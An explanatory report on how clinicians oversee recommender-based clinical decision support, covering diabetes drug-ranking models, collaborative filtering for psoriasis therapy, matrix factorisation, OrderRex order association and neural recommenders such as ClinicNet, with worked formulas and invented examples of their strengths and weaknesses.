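# Clinician oversight of recommender-based clinical decision support

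## Clinical recommenders and the clinician's part in checking them

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician advice or information about a particular patient during care. Some of these systems resemble the recommenders on shopping and film sites. They score many possible treatments, tests or orders and show the highest-ranked ones to the clinician, who decides what to do with them.

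*Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that decision with a woman whose type 2 diabetes began at 58. Her body mass index is 30, and her HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the past two to three months, is 8.1%, above the usual target. Suppose that metformin, the usual first drug, no longer controls her glucose. Her clinician enters nine routine facts about her into an online prediction model covering five classes of drug. Three classes have the highest predicted benefits, which are nearly equal: GLP-1 receptor agonists, which are mostly injections, and two kinds of tablet, SGLT2 inhibitors and thiazolidinediones. The predicted benefit is slightly higher for the GLP-1 drugs, but the confidence intervals overlap, so Mori and colleagues treat the choice as open and suggest that the patient's preferences could help decide it.

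The clinician has to consider more than which drug class ranks highest. Heart failure is a reason to avoid a thiazolidinedione and favour an SGLT2 inhibitor, whatever the predicted glucose. The patient may refuse injections, or the drug may cost too much. A gap in the model's data is harder to notice. Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, built this model without semaglutide, a widely used GLP-1 drug, because their records held only 679 suitable cases. A clinician who reads "GLP-1" on the screen and prescribes semaglutide is therefore going beyond the data behind the prediction.

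Clinicians may have to justify a prescription even when they follow the recommender's top suggestion. In Diabetes on the Net's *Predicting optimal drug choice for glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, a practising clinician notes that the model will often favour GLP-1 drugs, particularly for women, where guidelines such as those of NICE, England's guideline body, may not. The prescriber then has to document the reasons.

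### Written rules and learned patterns

Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, divide CDSS into two families. In a knowledge-based system people write IF-THEN rules, drawing on guidelines, published research or local practice: if the patient takes drug X and the clinician orders drug Y, then show a warning. A data-driven system has no such list. Its output comes from statistical patterns that a program has extracted from stored records. Recommenders mostly belong here, whether they use collaborative filtering, which works from the records of similar patients or from items that tend to occur together, or a trained neural network. (The five-class diabetes model is a regression model, a simpler relative that also ends in a ranking.)

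A clinician who doubts a rule can look it up, see which condition triggered it and discover, say, that the record lists an allergy the patient never had. A learned score can't be checked this way because there is no rule to look up. Rules can still be incomplete, however. Greenes (2014), in *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support*, points out that guidelines usually cannot cover every combination of circumstances, and that they may not cover a patient's other diseases and drugs at all.

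One common knowledge-based tool in hospitals is the order set, a list of orders that a hospital committee has written in advance for a clinical situation, such as admission for pneumonia. These lists have to be kept current, and *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* reports 1,496 of them at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, trained a neural network on Stanford hospital records to predict what clinicians would order in the next 24 hours, and compared its lists with the order sets that clinicians had opened. Clinicians ordered about 15% of the items on the order sets and about 32% of the items on the network's lists, and each kind of list covered a little under half of what they ordered. An unused item is not necessarily wrong, and the figures suggest that clinicians routinely pass over most of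 a list, so doing so should not be read as distrust of the software.

Some systems combine the two families. Wang and colleagues used a network to predict which existing order set a clinician would want, so a committee still writes the order sets. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), from the company Metadvice and the University of Bern, instead turned diabetes guidelines into a decision tree, trained a neural network to reproduce it, and then trained the network further on the outcomes of past treatment. During this further training, the network's agreement with the guidelines fell from 85% to 67%. They plan to display the guideline's recommendation next to the network's, which would at least let the clinician see where the two differ.

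### What a high score means

Two recommenders can calculate quite different things and still show lists that look identical. Here *x* stands for the information about the patient in the record, and *a* stands for a candidate treatment.

A recommender may estimate P(*a* | *x*), the probability that a clinician with this patient would order *a*. Kurasawa, Waki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers*, did this for 44 diabetes drugs, using prescriptions by endocrinologists at the University of Tokyo Hospital, in the hope of helping doctors who are not specialists. They report an area under the curve of 0.993, which means roughly that the model scores a drug the endocrinologist prescribed above one the endocrinologist did not prescribe 99.3% of the time. Part of that figure probably reflects renewals, because the inputs include the past year's prescriptions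 and doctors mostly renew diabetes drugs from visit to visit. Either way, the score measures how closely the model's choices match those of specialists. Kurasawa and colleagues left contraindications for future work. Wang and colleagues warn that a model of this type may not be suitable where past ordering was incorrect.

A recommender may instead estimate E[*Y*(*a*) | *x*], the expected value of some outcome *Y* if this patient takes *a*. Dennis and colleagues chose HbA1c after 12 months as the outcome and fitted their model to 100,107 occasions on which a patient in England started a drug. Only 15.2% of 212,166 drug starts in their records were of the class that the model ranked first, and the figure since 2019 is 17.8%. A program trained to copy those prescribers would also learn to choose the classes that the model ranked lower. The prescribers were not necessarily wrong in all those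 cases, since they also had to consider kidney function, cost and injections. But the drug that doctors usually choose may not be the one that lowers glucose most, so a clinician needs to know whether the list is ranked by usual practice or by expected effect on glucose.

The most ambitious target is the action with the best long-term result. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for choosing sequences of actions, scores each action by E[*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + … | *x*, *a*]. Each *R* is a score for the patient's health in one later period, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives distant periods less weight. The estimate depends on an assumption about every later treatment decision. It also depends on how many points someone chose to subtract for a stroke compared with an episode of low blood sugar. A clinician who would choose different numbers has a reason to depart from the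 ranking even if every prediction behind it is accurate.

### The work of oversight and its two errors

Clinician oversight means being able, in practice, to notice a poor recommendation, judge it, and change or refuse it before it affects the patient. It also includes reporting, because an unreported refusal leaves the same advice in place for the next patient.

Physicians have long needed to check a computer's advice before acting on it. Greenes gave two reasons: the computer lacks some of what the clinician can see, and its model omits considerations that a physician routinely weighs. Checking takes more than the authority to refuse. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of his or her own conduct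 (an exhausted person is not), and want to do the job properly. A "decline" button meets only the first condition. Faas and colleagues studied the marking of student tests, not medicine, but their finding about limited time is relevant to clinicians too. Participants had 20 minutes to check the software's marks on 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

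Lozhkina and colleagues showed 12 general practitioners and 12 endocrinologists cases in which their model departed from the guidelines, and recorded how the doctors judged, changed or refused its recommendations. For one group of patients, the model replaced insulin with an SGLT2 inhibitor. The general practitioners found this recommendation useful but wanted to change it by tapering the insulin. For another group, whose HbA1c averaged 8.3%, the model withdrew insulin, and both the general practitioners and the endocrinologists resisted because glucose was already too high. The study collected opinions on paper cases, so it does not show whether the model or the doctors were right.

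Oversight can fail in two ways. The clinician accepts wrong advice, or rejects right advice. Take an invented example in which 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the clinician catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. Then 4 wrong recommendations get through, and 9 of the 90 right ones go to waste. In general, with *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them wrong, a catch rate *c* and a false-rejection rate *f*:

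- wrong recommendations accepted = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)
- right recommendations rejected = *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*

Checking reduced the share of wrong recommendations among those that reached patients from 10% to 4.7% (4 of the 85 that the clinician followed). But 9 of the clinician's 15 refusals were mistakes. A colleague who refused 15 of the 100 recommendations at random would have the same rate of overrides (recorded decisions not to follow a recommendation) but would let 8.5 wrong ones through on average, so their override rates alone would not show which of them was checking better. Mistaken refusals would remain a problem even with better software. If only 2 recommendations in 100 were wrong and the clinician still refused the same proportions of right and wrong ones, about 10 of every 11 refusals would be mistaken.

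Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Mori and colleagues report that in 76.4% of the English drug starts, the model rated two or more drug classes about equally good for lowering HbA1c, so a clinician who chooses the second-ranked class over the first often gives up very little HbA1c reduction. Accepting a drug that the patient's kidneys cannot tolerate is a worse mistake.

Two well-known habits affect these rates. Automation bias means accepting a system's advice when the available information shows that it is wrong, and it lowers the catch rate. A clinician who had no means of knowing better is not showing automation bias. Alert fatigue means paying less attention to warnings because many of them are irrelevant. Sutton and colleagues describe clinicians who have seen so many trivial alerts that they dismiss the important ones too. A clinician who dismisses or accepts every recommendation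 is not overseeing the system. Dismissing them all gives a perfect catch rate but wastes the 90 right ones, while accepting them all wastes none but lets the 10 wrong ones through.

Software designers have some say in the clinician's role. Greenes describes a range of arrangements, from a system that blocks a dangerous dose, through one that lets the clinician proceed after giving a reason, to one that only comments on orders the clinician has already written. This report uses the working name "guided recommendation" for a design in which the system offers ranked options within limits set by guidelines and the clinician, who then chooses, changes or refuses them. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar design, in which a physician selects a treatment plan from computer-generated candidates and tailors it.

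There are good practical reasons to let clinicians choose a treatment ranked below the top one. *Causal deep learning reveals the comparative effectiveness of antihyperglycemic treatments*, a study that ranked diabetes regimens, notes that a clinician may want the best option among those that change the current regimen least, use few drugs, or avoid injections. The clinician may also have facts that this model lacked, including body mass index and how long the patient has had diabetes.

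### Why chronic disease is a demanding case

A wrong antibiotic for a simple infection usually becomes apparent within days, but a poor choice of diabetes drug is much harder to detect. Dennis and colleagues note that glucose control tends to worsen over the years and that most people need further drugs after the first. Clinicians therefore face similar choices repeatedly. Each prescription also enters the record that the recommender uses for later recommendations, so a poor choice that the clinician misses can go uncorrected for a long time and come to look like part of the patient's normal treatment.

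Most patients with diabetes also have other conditions. In the Swiss clinic data that Lozhkina and colleagues used, patients had chronic kidney disease in 46% of the 853 courses of treatment and heart failure in 14%, but the researchers designed their model to target only glucose and weight. Mori and colleagues warn that the best drug for one outcome may not be the best for another. When it isn't, a single ranking hides a decision about which outcome matters most, and the clinician has to reconsider that decision.

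Clinicians also wait a long time to see whether a treatment worked. HbA1c takes months to show the effect of a new drug, and damage to the eyes, kidneys and heart takes years to appear. Dennis and colleagues cite a British trial in which the benefits of early glucose control persisted for up to 24 years. By the time a result arrives, the patient may have lost weight, stopped taking the tablets or added another drug, any of which could also affect the result. A clinician can therefore follow a recommender's advice for years and still have little personal evidence of whether it was good.

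### What each kind of evidence can show

Because clinicians learn so slowly from bedside experience, the case for or against these systems has to come from research. Research methods differ a good deal in what they can establish. Mathematical analysis shows what follows from stated assumptions. The formulas above, for example, show the consequences of a 60% catch rate, but not whether real clinicians achieve one.

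Offline evaluation tests a recommender on stored records, without showing its output to clinicians who are treating patients. It can measure how well a ranking matches past orders or outcomes. Matching past orders is a weak test if those orders were poor, so Ip, Prahalad and colleagues (2022) had good reason to survey experts as well in *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral*. Neither the offline test nor the survey involves a clinician deciding whether to accept advice for a patient they are treating. Natarajan and colleagues object on similar grounds to judging such systems by accuracy alone when a human makes the final decision.

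Design studies show clinicians a prototype and can reveal what they misread, want or would refuse. In experiments on simulated cases, researchers know the right answer and can plant wrong advice, so they can measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. But the setting is artificial, since no real patient is at risk and no other patients are waiting.

The remaining evidence comes from live care, though it is uneven. Lozhkina and colleagues suggest starting with a silent phase, in which the model runs on current patients and nobody acts on its output. This tests the predictions but not clinicians' oversight. Usage records show how often clinicians override the tool, but these counts are ambiguous, as described earlier. A feasibility study without a comparison group can show whether practices manage to use the software at all. *Study protocol for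 an open-label, single-arm, mixed methods feasibility study* describes one for a diabetes tool in general practice. Finding out whether patients do better requires a comparison, preferably a randomised one. Mori and colleagues propose a diabetes trial in which some healthcare providers use the treatment algorithm and others do not, and they describe trials of precision medicine in diabetes as scarce.

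## How collaborative filtering ranks treatments

A film site can store its customers' ratings in a table with one row per customer and one column per film. Most cells are empty because no customer has seen most of the films. Collaborative filtering uses the filled cells to estimate the empty ones, and the site recommends the films with the highest estimates. In a clinical version, the rows are patients, the columns are treatments, and each filled cell records a measure of how one patient did on one treatment.

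Empty cells are harder to interpret in medicine than in film recommendation, where a customer may never have heard of the film. A patient may not have had a drug because their kidneys could not tolerate it, because it was not yet on the market, or because an earlier drug worked. Hao and Blair (2016), in *A comparative study*, similarly note that a missing diagnosis may only mean that nobody has made it yet. The basic method ignores such reasons and estimates a score for every empty cell, so a drug that would harm the patient can still rank first. A separate safety rule or the clinician has to remove it.

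Gräßer, Beckert and colleagues (2017), in *Therapy Decision Support Based on Recommender System Methods*, built a table of this kind for psoriasis, a chronic autoimmune skin disease. Their records from University Hospital Dresden covered 1,111 consultations with 213 patients and 15 systemic therapies, which are drugs that act throughout the body. Each consultation has its own row, and the program ignores a patient's own earlier rows when it searches for similar cases. It scores only treatments that the patient has not yet had, so it cannot suggest returning to one that used to work.

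### Turning a response into a score

Film customers supply their own star ratings. The Dresden records contained nothing so convenient, and Gräßer and colleagues had to construct a score from three pieces of information: a subjective rating of the treatment's effectiveness, the change in the patient's PASI, and whether the patient had any adverse effect. PASI, the Psoriasis Area and Severity Index, combines the area of affected skin with the severity of the lesions and runs from 0 (no disease) to 72. The score is a weighted average:

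score = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

- f₁ is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for effectiveness rated poor, moderate or good.
- f₂ = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × ΔPASI)), where ΔPASI is the change since the previous consultation. It equals 0.5 if PASI has not changed and approaches 1 as PASI falls further.
- f₃ is −0.25 if the patient had any adverse effect and 0 otherwise.
- The weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 0.25.

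For a patient whose treatment has a "good" rating and whose PASI fell by 10 points, f₁ is 0.75 and f₂ is 0.731. The score is (0.75 + 0.731) / 2.25 = 0.66 without an adverse effect and (0.75 + 0.731 − 0.0625) / 2.25 = 0.63 with one.

An adverse effect therefore lowers the score by 0.03. A patient who had one while their PASI fell by 13.5 points would score about the same as a patient who had none and whose PASI fell by 10. The formula also counts every adverse effect equally, whether it was a passing headache or liver damage. Gräßer and colleagues set the weight at 0.25 because the collaborative recommender performed better when adverse effects counted for less. That reason is technical, and a clinician might well disagree with the result. With a weight of 1, the scores without and with an adverse effect would be 0.49 and 0.41, a gap three times as wide. A clinician treating someone with a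 damaged liver can't correct for the developers' choice without knowing about it, so the screen should show the weight, or show benefit and harm separately.

The score uses the number of PASI points lost, and a patient with mild disease has few to lose. A patient who goes from 8 to 0 has clear skin but gets an f₂ of 0.69, which is lower than the 0.82 for a patient who goes from 30 to 15 and is still quite ill. If a patient took two drugs between consultations, each drug gets credit for the whole change.

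Missing data also affect the score. When a component is missing, the program drops it from the top and bottom of the fraction. The PASI change was available for only 42% of treatments. The patient above, with no adverse effect and no PASI record, would score 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60 instead of 0.66 after the same response. The effectiveness rating was available for only 24% of treatments in patients' earlier histories. Read literally, the formula gives a past treatment with neither a rating nor a PASI change a score of 0, which is lower than the score of a treatment rated "poor".

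### Finding and using similar patients

The neighbourhood method predicts a patient's response to a treatment from the most similar past cases, called the patient's "neighbours". It represents the patient as a row of scores for the treatments already tried, on the assumption that these responses help predict responses to other drugs. The program then measures how similar this row is to each past patient's row, using only the treatments that both patients have tried.

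Gräßer and colleagues compared several measures of similarity. Write r(v,m) for the score of patient v on treatment m, and r(k,m) for the score of a past patient k. Cosine similarity is

cosine(v,k) = Σ r(v,m) r(k,m) / [√Σ r(v,m)² × √Σ r(k,m)²]

where each sum runs over the shared treatments. Pearson correlation first subtracts each patient's average score, r̄:

Pearson(v,k) = Σ (r(v,m) − r̄(v)) (r(k,m) − r̄(k)) / [√Σ (r(v,m) − r̄(v))² × √Σ (r(k,m) − r̄(k))²]

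The similarity score between two patients ranges from −1 to 1. It is high when the treatments that worked better than one patient's average also worked better than the other's, even if one patient responded less well to every treatment.

The program keeps the K most similar cases and predicts the new patient's score on an untried treatment as a weighted average of the neighbours' scores, in which s(v,k) is the similarity:

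predicted score = Σ s(v,k) r(k,m) / Σ s(v,k)

Finally, it sorts the treatments by predicted score. The table below shows invented data for a new patient who has tried treatments A, B and C, and for three past patients who have tried all five treatments.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | ? | ? | | |
| Patient 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
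| Patient 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Patient 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.82 | −1.00 |

Patient 3 did well on the two treatments that did not help the new patient and badly on the one that did. The Pearson correlation between their scores is −1, but the cosine similarity is still 0.82 because all the scores are positive numbers.

Suppose that the program uses Pearson correlation and keeps the two nearest neighbours, patients 1 and 2. The predictions are:

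- D: (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.4) / (0.98 + 0.76) = 0.63
- E: (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.6) / (0.98 + 0.76) = 0.54

D comes first. If the program uses cosine similarity and keeps all three neighbours, D falls to 0.51, E rises to 0.65, and the order reverses. Cosine similarity with only patients 1 and 2 would put D first again, at 0.60 against 0.55. With so little data, the developers' choice of formula and number of neighbours can decide which drug ranks first for the same patient.

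If only patient 2 had tried a sixth treatment, F, with a score of 0.7, F's predicted score would also be 0.70, because the weighted average of one number is that number. F would then rank first in either version. A clinician who sees "F: 0.70" next to "D: 0.63" cannot tell that F's score comes from a single patient unless the display also shows the number of patients behind each score.

Similarity becomes unreliable when patients have few treatments in common. If two patients share only one treatment, their cosine similarity is 1 whatever their positive scores were. If they share two, the Pearson correlation over those two is 1 or −1, or undefined if either patient's scores are tied. This is a practical concern because each Dresden patient had tried only a small fraction of the 15 drugs. One remedy is to shrink the similarity when the overlap is small, but Gräßer and colleagues found that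 this did not help their collaborative recommender.

The neighbourhood method has one advantage for oversight, which is that a clinician can inspect the neighbours. A clinician who can open their records may notice if a recommendation rests on patients who were all forty years younger than the current patient, or who all took a second drug at the same time.

### What the psoriasis study found

Weighting the neighbours by similarity worked better than taking a plain average. Pearson correlation gave the best recommendations, especially with many neighbours. Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the treatments instead of their scores, predicted the scores slightly better but matched the other measures on recommendations only when the neighbourhood was very small. Gräßer and colleagues also tried adjusting for each patient's average response, as is common with film ratings because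 some customers rate everything highly. This made the predictions worse, since an average over two or three treatments is a poor measure of how a patient generally responds.

Prediction error was lowest with about 75 neighbours, and the final version used 100. Those 100 are about 9% of all the consultations in the table, so calling them "similar patients" somewhat overstates their similarity.

To test the rankings, the researchers took the top three treatments for each consultation and checked those that the patient had received. Precision was the share of these with a good response (a score of at least 0.5). The final system, which combined the collaborative method with a second one for patients without a treatment history, reached a precision of 79.78%.

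This figure is less impressive than it looks. If the top three included a drug that no doctor had prescribed at that consultation, the records could not show whether it would have worked, so it was not counted for or against the system. The researchers also calculated precision only from consultations where at least one treatment had produced a good response, which were 61.48% of all consultations for the collaborative method. This excluded consultations where every treatment failed, when a clinician would especially want to know whether the system had been wrong. The study does not compare the figure with the success rate of the dermatologists' own choices. Doctors also choose drugs for reasons that affect the outcome, so even a correct prediction of past responses would not prove that the drug caused them.

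No dermatologist used the list in this study. Graf, Tesch and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance of a digital therapy recommender system for psoriasis*, later ran a survey on whether such a system would be acceptable.

It is also unclear whether collaborative filtering was the best method for these data. Gräßer and colleagues chose it because it can handle missing data and mixed types of information, but they did not test it against other kinds of machine learning. Hao and Blair did so on four public medical data sets, predicting one outcome per person: obesity, survival over 180 days, chronic kidney disease, or the type of a skin disease. Collaborative filtering did worse than logistic regression and random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) on every data set and at every level of missing data, by a sizable margin. Hao and Blair also describe an earlier study of 4,557 heart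 patients, by Hassan and colleagues, in which collaborative filtering did better than the methods it was compared with.

Hao and Blair's result is evidence against using neighbour-based methods where an ordinary prediction model would work. It applies less directly to the Dresden table, because most of a psoriasis patient's row is empty. In Hao and Blair's data sets, no predictor was missing more than 16% of its values before they deleted more for the experiment.

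### Patients and treatments without a history

The collaborative method needs at least one earlier treatment with a recorded response. In 14.67% of the Dresden consultations there was none, so the method could not choose neighbours or rank treatments. This is the cold start problem, a recommender's inability to score a patient or treatment with little or no recorded history. It affects patients about to start their first systemic drug and those whose earlier treatment elsewhere never reached the hospital's records.

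Gräßer and colleagues dealt with new patients by comparing them on other information, such as age, sex, type of psoriasis and other illnesses. These facts come in different forms, and many are missing. Body weight, for example, was available for only 51% of consultations. The researchers therefore used the Gower similarity coefficient, which compares patients one attribute at a time and averages the results:

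Gower(v,k) = Σ δ(a) w(a) ρ(a) / Σ δ(a) w(a)

Here ρ(a) is the similarity of the two patients on attribute a, from 0 to 1, and w(a) is the attribute's weight. δ(a) is 1 if the attribute is known for both patients and 0 otherwise, so the calculation skips attributes with missing values. For a category such as sex, ρ is 1 if the patients match and 0 if they don't. For a number, it is 1 minus the difference divided by the range in the data. Birth years in Dresden ran from 1931 to 1998, a range of 67 years, so patients born in 1960 and 1975 have a birth-year similarity of 1 − 15/67 = 0.78. If they are of the same sex, have different types of psoriasis, and one has no recorded body weight, then with equal attribute weights their overall similarity is (0.78 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.59.

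This method can rank treatments for a patient on the first visit, but its predictions were clearly worse than those of the collaborative method. Gräßer and colleagues think unimportant attributes had too much influence on the similarity and important ones too little. With equal weights, for instance, family status counts as much as the type of psoriasis.

The combined system used the collaborative method for consultations with a treatment history and the Gower method for the remaining 14.67%, so every consultation received a recommendation. The researchers also tested a cruder substitute for the Gower method, which recommended the treatments with the best average response across the whole database. Precision was 78.51% with this substitute and 79.78% with the Gower method. The difference is small partly because the two versions can differ only on that 14.67% of consultations, but it suggests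 that a "personal" recommendation for a new patient may be little better than a list of the drugs that usually do well. The clinician should know which method produced the list, since a list for a first visit looks the same as one based on years of treatment history.

Matching patients by Gower similarity does not help rank a new drug that none of them has taken. Until enough doctors have prescribed the drug without the recommender's help, it will either be missing from the list or have a score based on only a few patients. Semaglutide was missing from the five-class diabetes model for a similar reason. Clinicians should not interpret a new drug's absence from a ranking as evidence against it.

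### Matrix factorisation

Comparing rows directly works badly when patients share few treatments. Matrix factorisation gets round this by describing every patient and every treatment with a short list of numbers, known as hidden factors. If patient v has the list p(v) and treatment m has the list q(m), each with F numbers, the predicted score is

r̂(v,m) = p₁(v) q₁(m) + p₂(v) q₂(m) + … + p_F(v) q_F(m)

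With two factors, a patient described by (0.8, 0.2) and a treatment described by (0.7, 0.5) give a prediction of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

Nobody enters these numbers by hand. The program starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (r(v,m) − r̂(v,m))² + λ (Σ p² + Σ q²)

The first sum covers only the filled cells and measures how far the predictions are from the recorded scores. The second part penalises large numbers, which stops the program from assigning extreme values to a patient with only one or two recorded responses. The developers choose the penalty's strength, λ, and the number of factors, F. After training, the program can fill the whole table by multiplying each patient's list by each treatment's list.

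Two patients who have never taken the same drug can end up with similar descriptions, because other patients' responses link them. But if a patient has no recorded responses, the program has nothing to fit that patient's description to, so the cold-start problem remains. The rankings also become harder to explain, because there is no small group of neighbours to inspect and "factor 2 is high" means nothing to a clinician.

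A related method produces factors that people can sometimes read. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting inpatient clinical order patterns with probabilistic topic models*, took the first 24 hours of hospital records from 10,655 Stanford patients and counted how often each order, abnormal test result and diagnosis occurred for each patient. Their program split this table into "topics", which are groups of items that tend to occur together. It ranks orders for a new patient by

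P(item | patient) = Σ P(item | topic) × P(topic | patient)

with the sum running over all topics. One of their illustrations is an admission that is 50% about heart failure, 30% about pneumonia and 20% about mechanical ventilation. Suppose that a diuretic makes up 5% of the items in the heart failure topic, 0.2% in the pneumonia topic and 1% in the ventilation topic. Its score is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.028. An antibiotic with shares of 0.1%, 4% and 1% would score 0.015 and rank lower.

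The program does not name its topics, so people have to look at the most common items in each one and decide what it represents. This doesn't always produce anything useful. One diabetes topic, for example, consisted largely of repeated diagnosis codes. When the topics do make sense, the clinician can check them against the patient's condition. If the system treats the admission as half about heart failure and the clinician knows that the patient's heart is healthy, the clinician can see why the diuretic is a poor suggestion.

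### Orders that occur together

Item association compares the columns of the table. A shopping site, for example, counts how often customers who bought one product also bought another, and recommends the products most strongly associated with those already in the basket. *OrderRex* (Chen, Podchiyska and Altman, 2015) applied the same idea to hospital orders, using one year of Stanford records with more than 18,000 patients and 5.4 million items, including orders, laboratory results and diagnosis codes.

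The program first discards rare items. *Automated Physician Order Recommendations and Outcome Predictions by Data-Mining Electronic Medical Records* (Chen and Altman, 2014) describes a cut-off of 256 occurrences, which reduced more than 17,000 different items to about 1,500 while keeping 94% of all entries in the records. This makes the counting manageable, but more than nine out of ten kinds of item, likely including treatments for rare diseases, can never appear on a list.

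Next, for every pair of items A and B, the program counts the patients who had both within 24 hours of each other, those who had only one, and those who had neither. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues describe this procedure for a later version of the program in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*. Timing matters because two antibiotics ordered within an hour of each other probably belong to the same plan, while two orders several days apart may be unrelated.

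The counts can produce different rankings. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia:

| Order | Patients with pneumonia (100) | Other patients (900) | Share with pneumonia who get it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 95 | 810 | 95% | 1.06 |
| Azithromycin | 60 | 40 | 60% | 13.5 |

The program can rank orders for pneumonia patients by probability or by relative risk, which is the share of pneumonia patients who get an order divided by the share of other patients who get it. Both rankings are correct, but they suit different purposes. The blood count ranks first by probability, though almost every patient in the hospital has one and the clinician hardly needs reminding. The antibiotic azithromycin ranks first by relative risk.

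The method can begin with a single diagnosis or a few early orders, so it does not need the patient's past treatment history and is practical in an emergency department. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the first evaluation, which tested the program on patients whose records were not used in the counting. The program received everything from each patient's first four hours in hospital and ranked the orders that might follow. The researchers then compared its top ten with what doctors ordered within 24 hours.

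On average, doctors had ordered 38% of the recommender's ten suggestions, compared with 33% of the items on a list of the hospital's most common orders, which was the same for every patient. The difference is about half an order per list. Chen and colleagues found a larger difference when they ranked suggestions by relative risk and gave more credit for anticipating uncommon orders. On that measure, the recommender captured 16% of what doctors went on to order, compared with 4% for the common list. The recommender's advantage was therefore greater for less common orders, although it still missed most of them.

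The same pair counts can link early events to outcomes as well as to orders. In predicting events within 30 days, the program had an area under the curve of 0.84 for death and 0.68 for readmission. Atlas of Science reports the first figure as 84% accuracy, but area under the curve measures how well the program ranks patients by risk, not the share of its predictions that are correct.

Ip and colleagues have since adapted the approach to recommend the first tests for children referred to hormone specialists. *Improving information retrieval from electronic health records using dynamic and multi-collaborative filtering* uses related techniques to suggest what a physician might look up in a patient's record. In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) tested OrderRex itself with 43 physicians working on simulated cases.

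Agreement with past orders does not show that the orders were good, and Atlas of Science asks whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". Orders that were right at the time can also become outdated. In the Stanford records for 2009, the orders most strongly associated with pneumonia included respiratory isolation and the influenza drug oseltamivir, because of the swine flu pandemic. By 2012, antibiotics had replaced both at the top of the list. A program trained only on the 2009 records would have kept recommending isolation and oseltamivir after the pandemic ended, and a clinician would have needed to know the age of the data to understand why.

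## How neural recommenders rank treatments

Matrix factorisation multiplies a patient's list of numbers by a treatment's, following the same rule for every patient and every drug. He, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, kept the two lists but passed them to a small neural network, a chain of simple calculations whose settings a program adjusts to fit the data. For a patient with list p and a treatment with list q, a version with one middle layer works like this:

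- z = p and q joined end to end
- h = max(0, Wz + b)
- score = σ(u · h), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

W, b and u are the adjustable settings. The middle step replaces negative results with 0, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Take the patient (0.8, 0.2) and the treatment (0.7, 0.5) from the matrix factorisation example, where the score was 0.66. Suppose that training has produced a middle layer with two units:

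- first unit: max(0, 0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5
- second unit: max(0, 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.2
- score: σ(2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2) = σ(0.8) = 0.69

If the patient's first number were 0.3, the first unit would be 0 and the score would be 0.45. At 0.1 the score would still be 0.45, whereas the matrix factorisation score would keep falling, from 0.31 to 0.17. The network can therefore represent a threshold, such as a level of kidney function below which a drug stops working.

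He and colleagues trained their network on a table of 1s and 0s, where a 1 means that a customer has used an item. They point out that a 1 does not prove the customer liked it. Training raises the scores for the 1s and lowers them for a random sample of the 0s. In a clinical table, a 1 would mean that a doctor prescribed the drug, so the score would reflect usual practice, and training would treat a suitable drug that nobody prescribed as a wrong answer.

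The extra flexibility may not be worth much. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) repeated the original tests, in which a program has to rank one withheld item among the top 10 of 101. Carefully tuned matrix factorisation succeeded for 72.9% of users on film data and 89.0% on data from the image-sharing site Pinterest, compared with 70.9% and 87.8% for a model combining the network with a product. A network can in principle imitate multiplication, but Rendle and colleagues found that it needs a great deal of data to do so accurately. The tests involved no patients, but hospitals usually have less data than film sites, so a developer who offers a hospital the neural version should have to show that it beats a well-tuned simple one.

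The network is even harder for clinicians to check than matrix factorisation, because it mixes the unnamed hidden factors in ways that nobody chose. The cold-start problem remains unless the developers calculate a new patient's list from facts such as age and diagnoses.

### From a patient's timeline to a list of orders

ClinicNet, the Stanford network built by Wang and colleagues, calculates its scores directly from the record, so it can handle a patient who was not in the training data. Every new entry in a patient's record produces a row of numbers. The row counts how often each item appeared in the previous day, 7 days and 30 days, and at any earlier time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a new patient who receives three orders for acetaminophen (paracetamol):

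| Moment | Past day | Past 7 days | Past 30 days | Any time before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second order, an hour later | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third order, 10 days later | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

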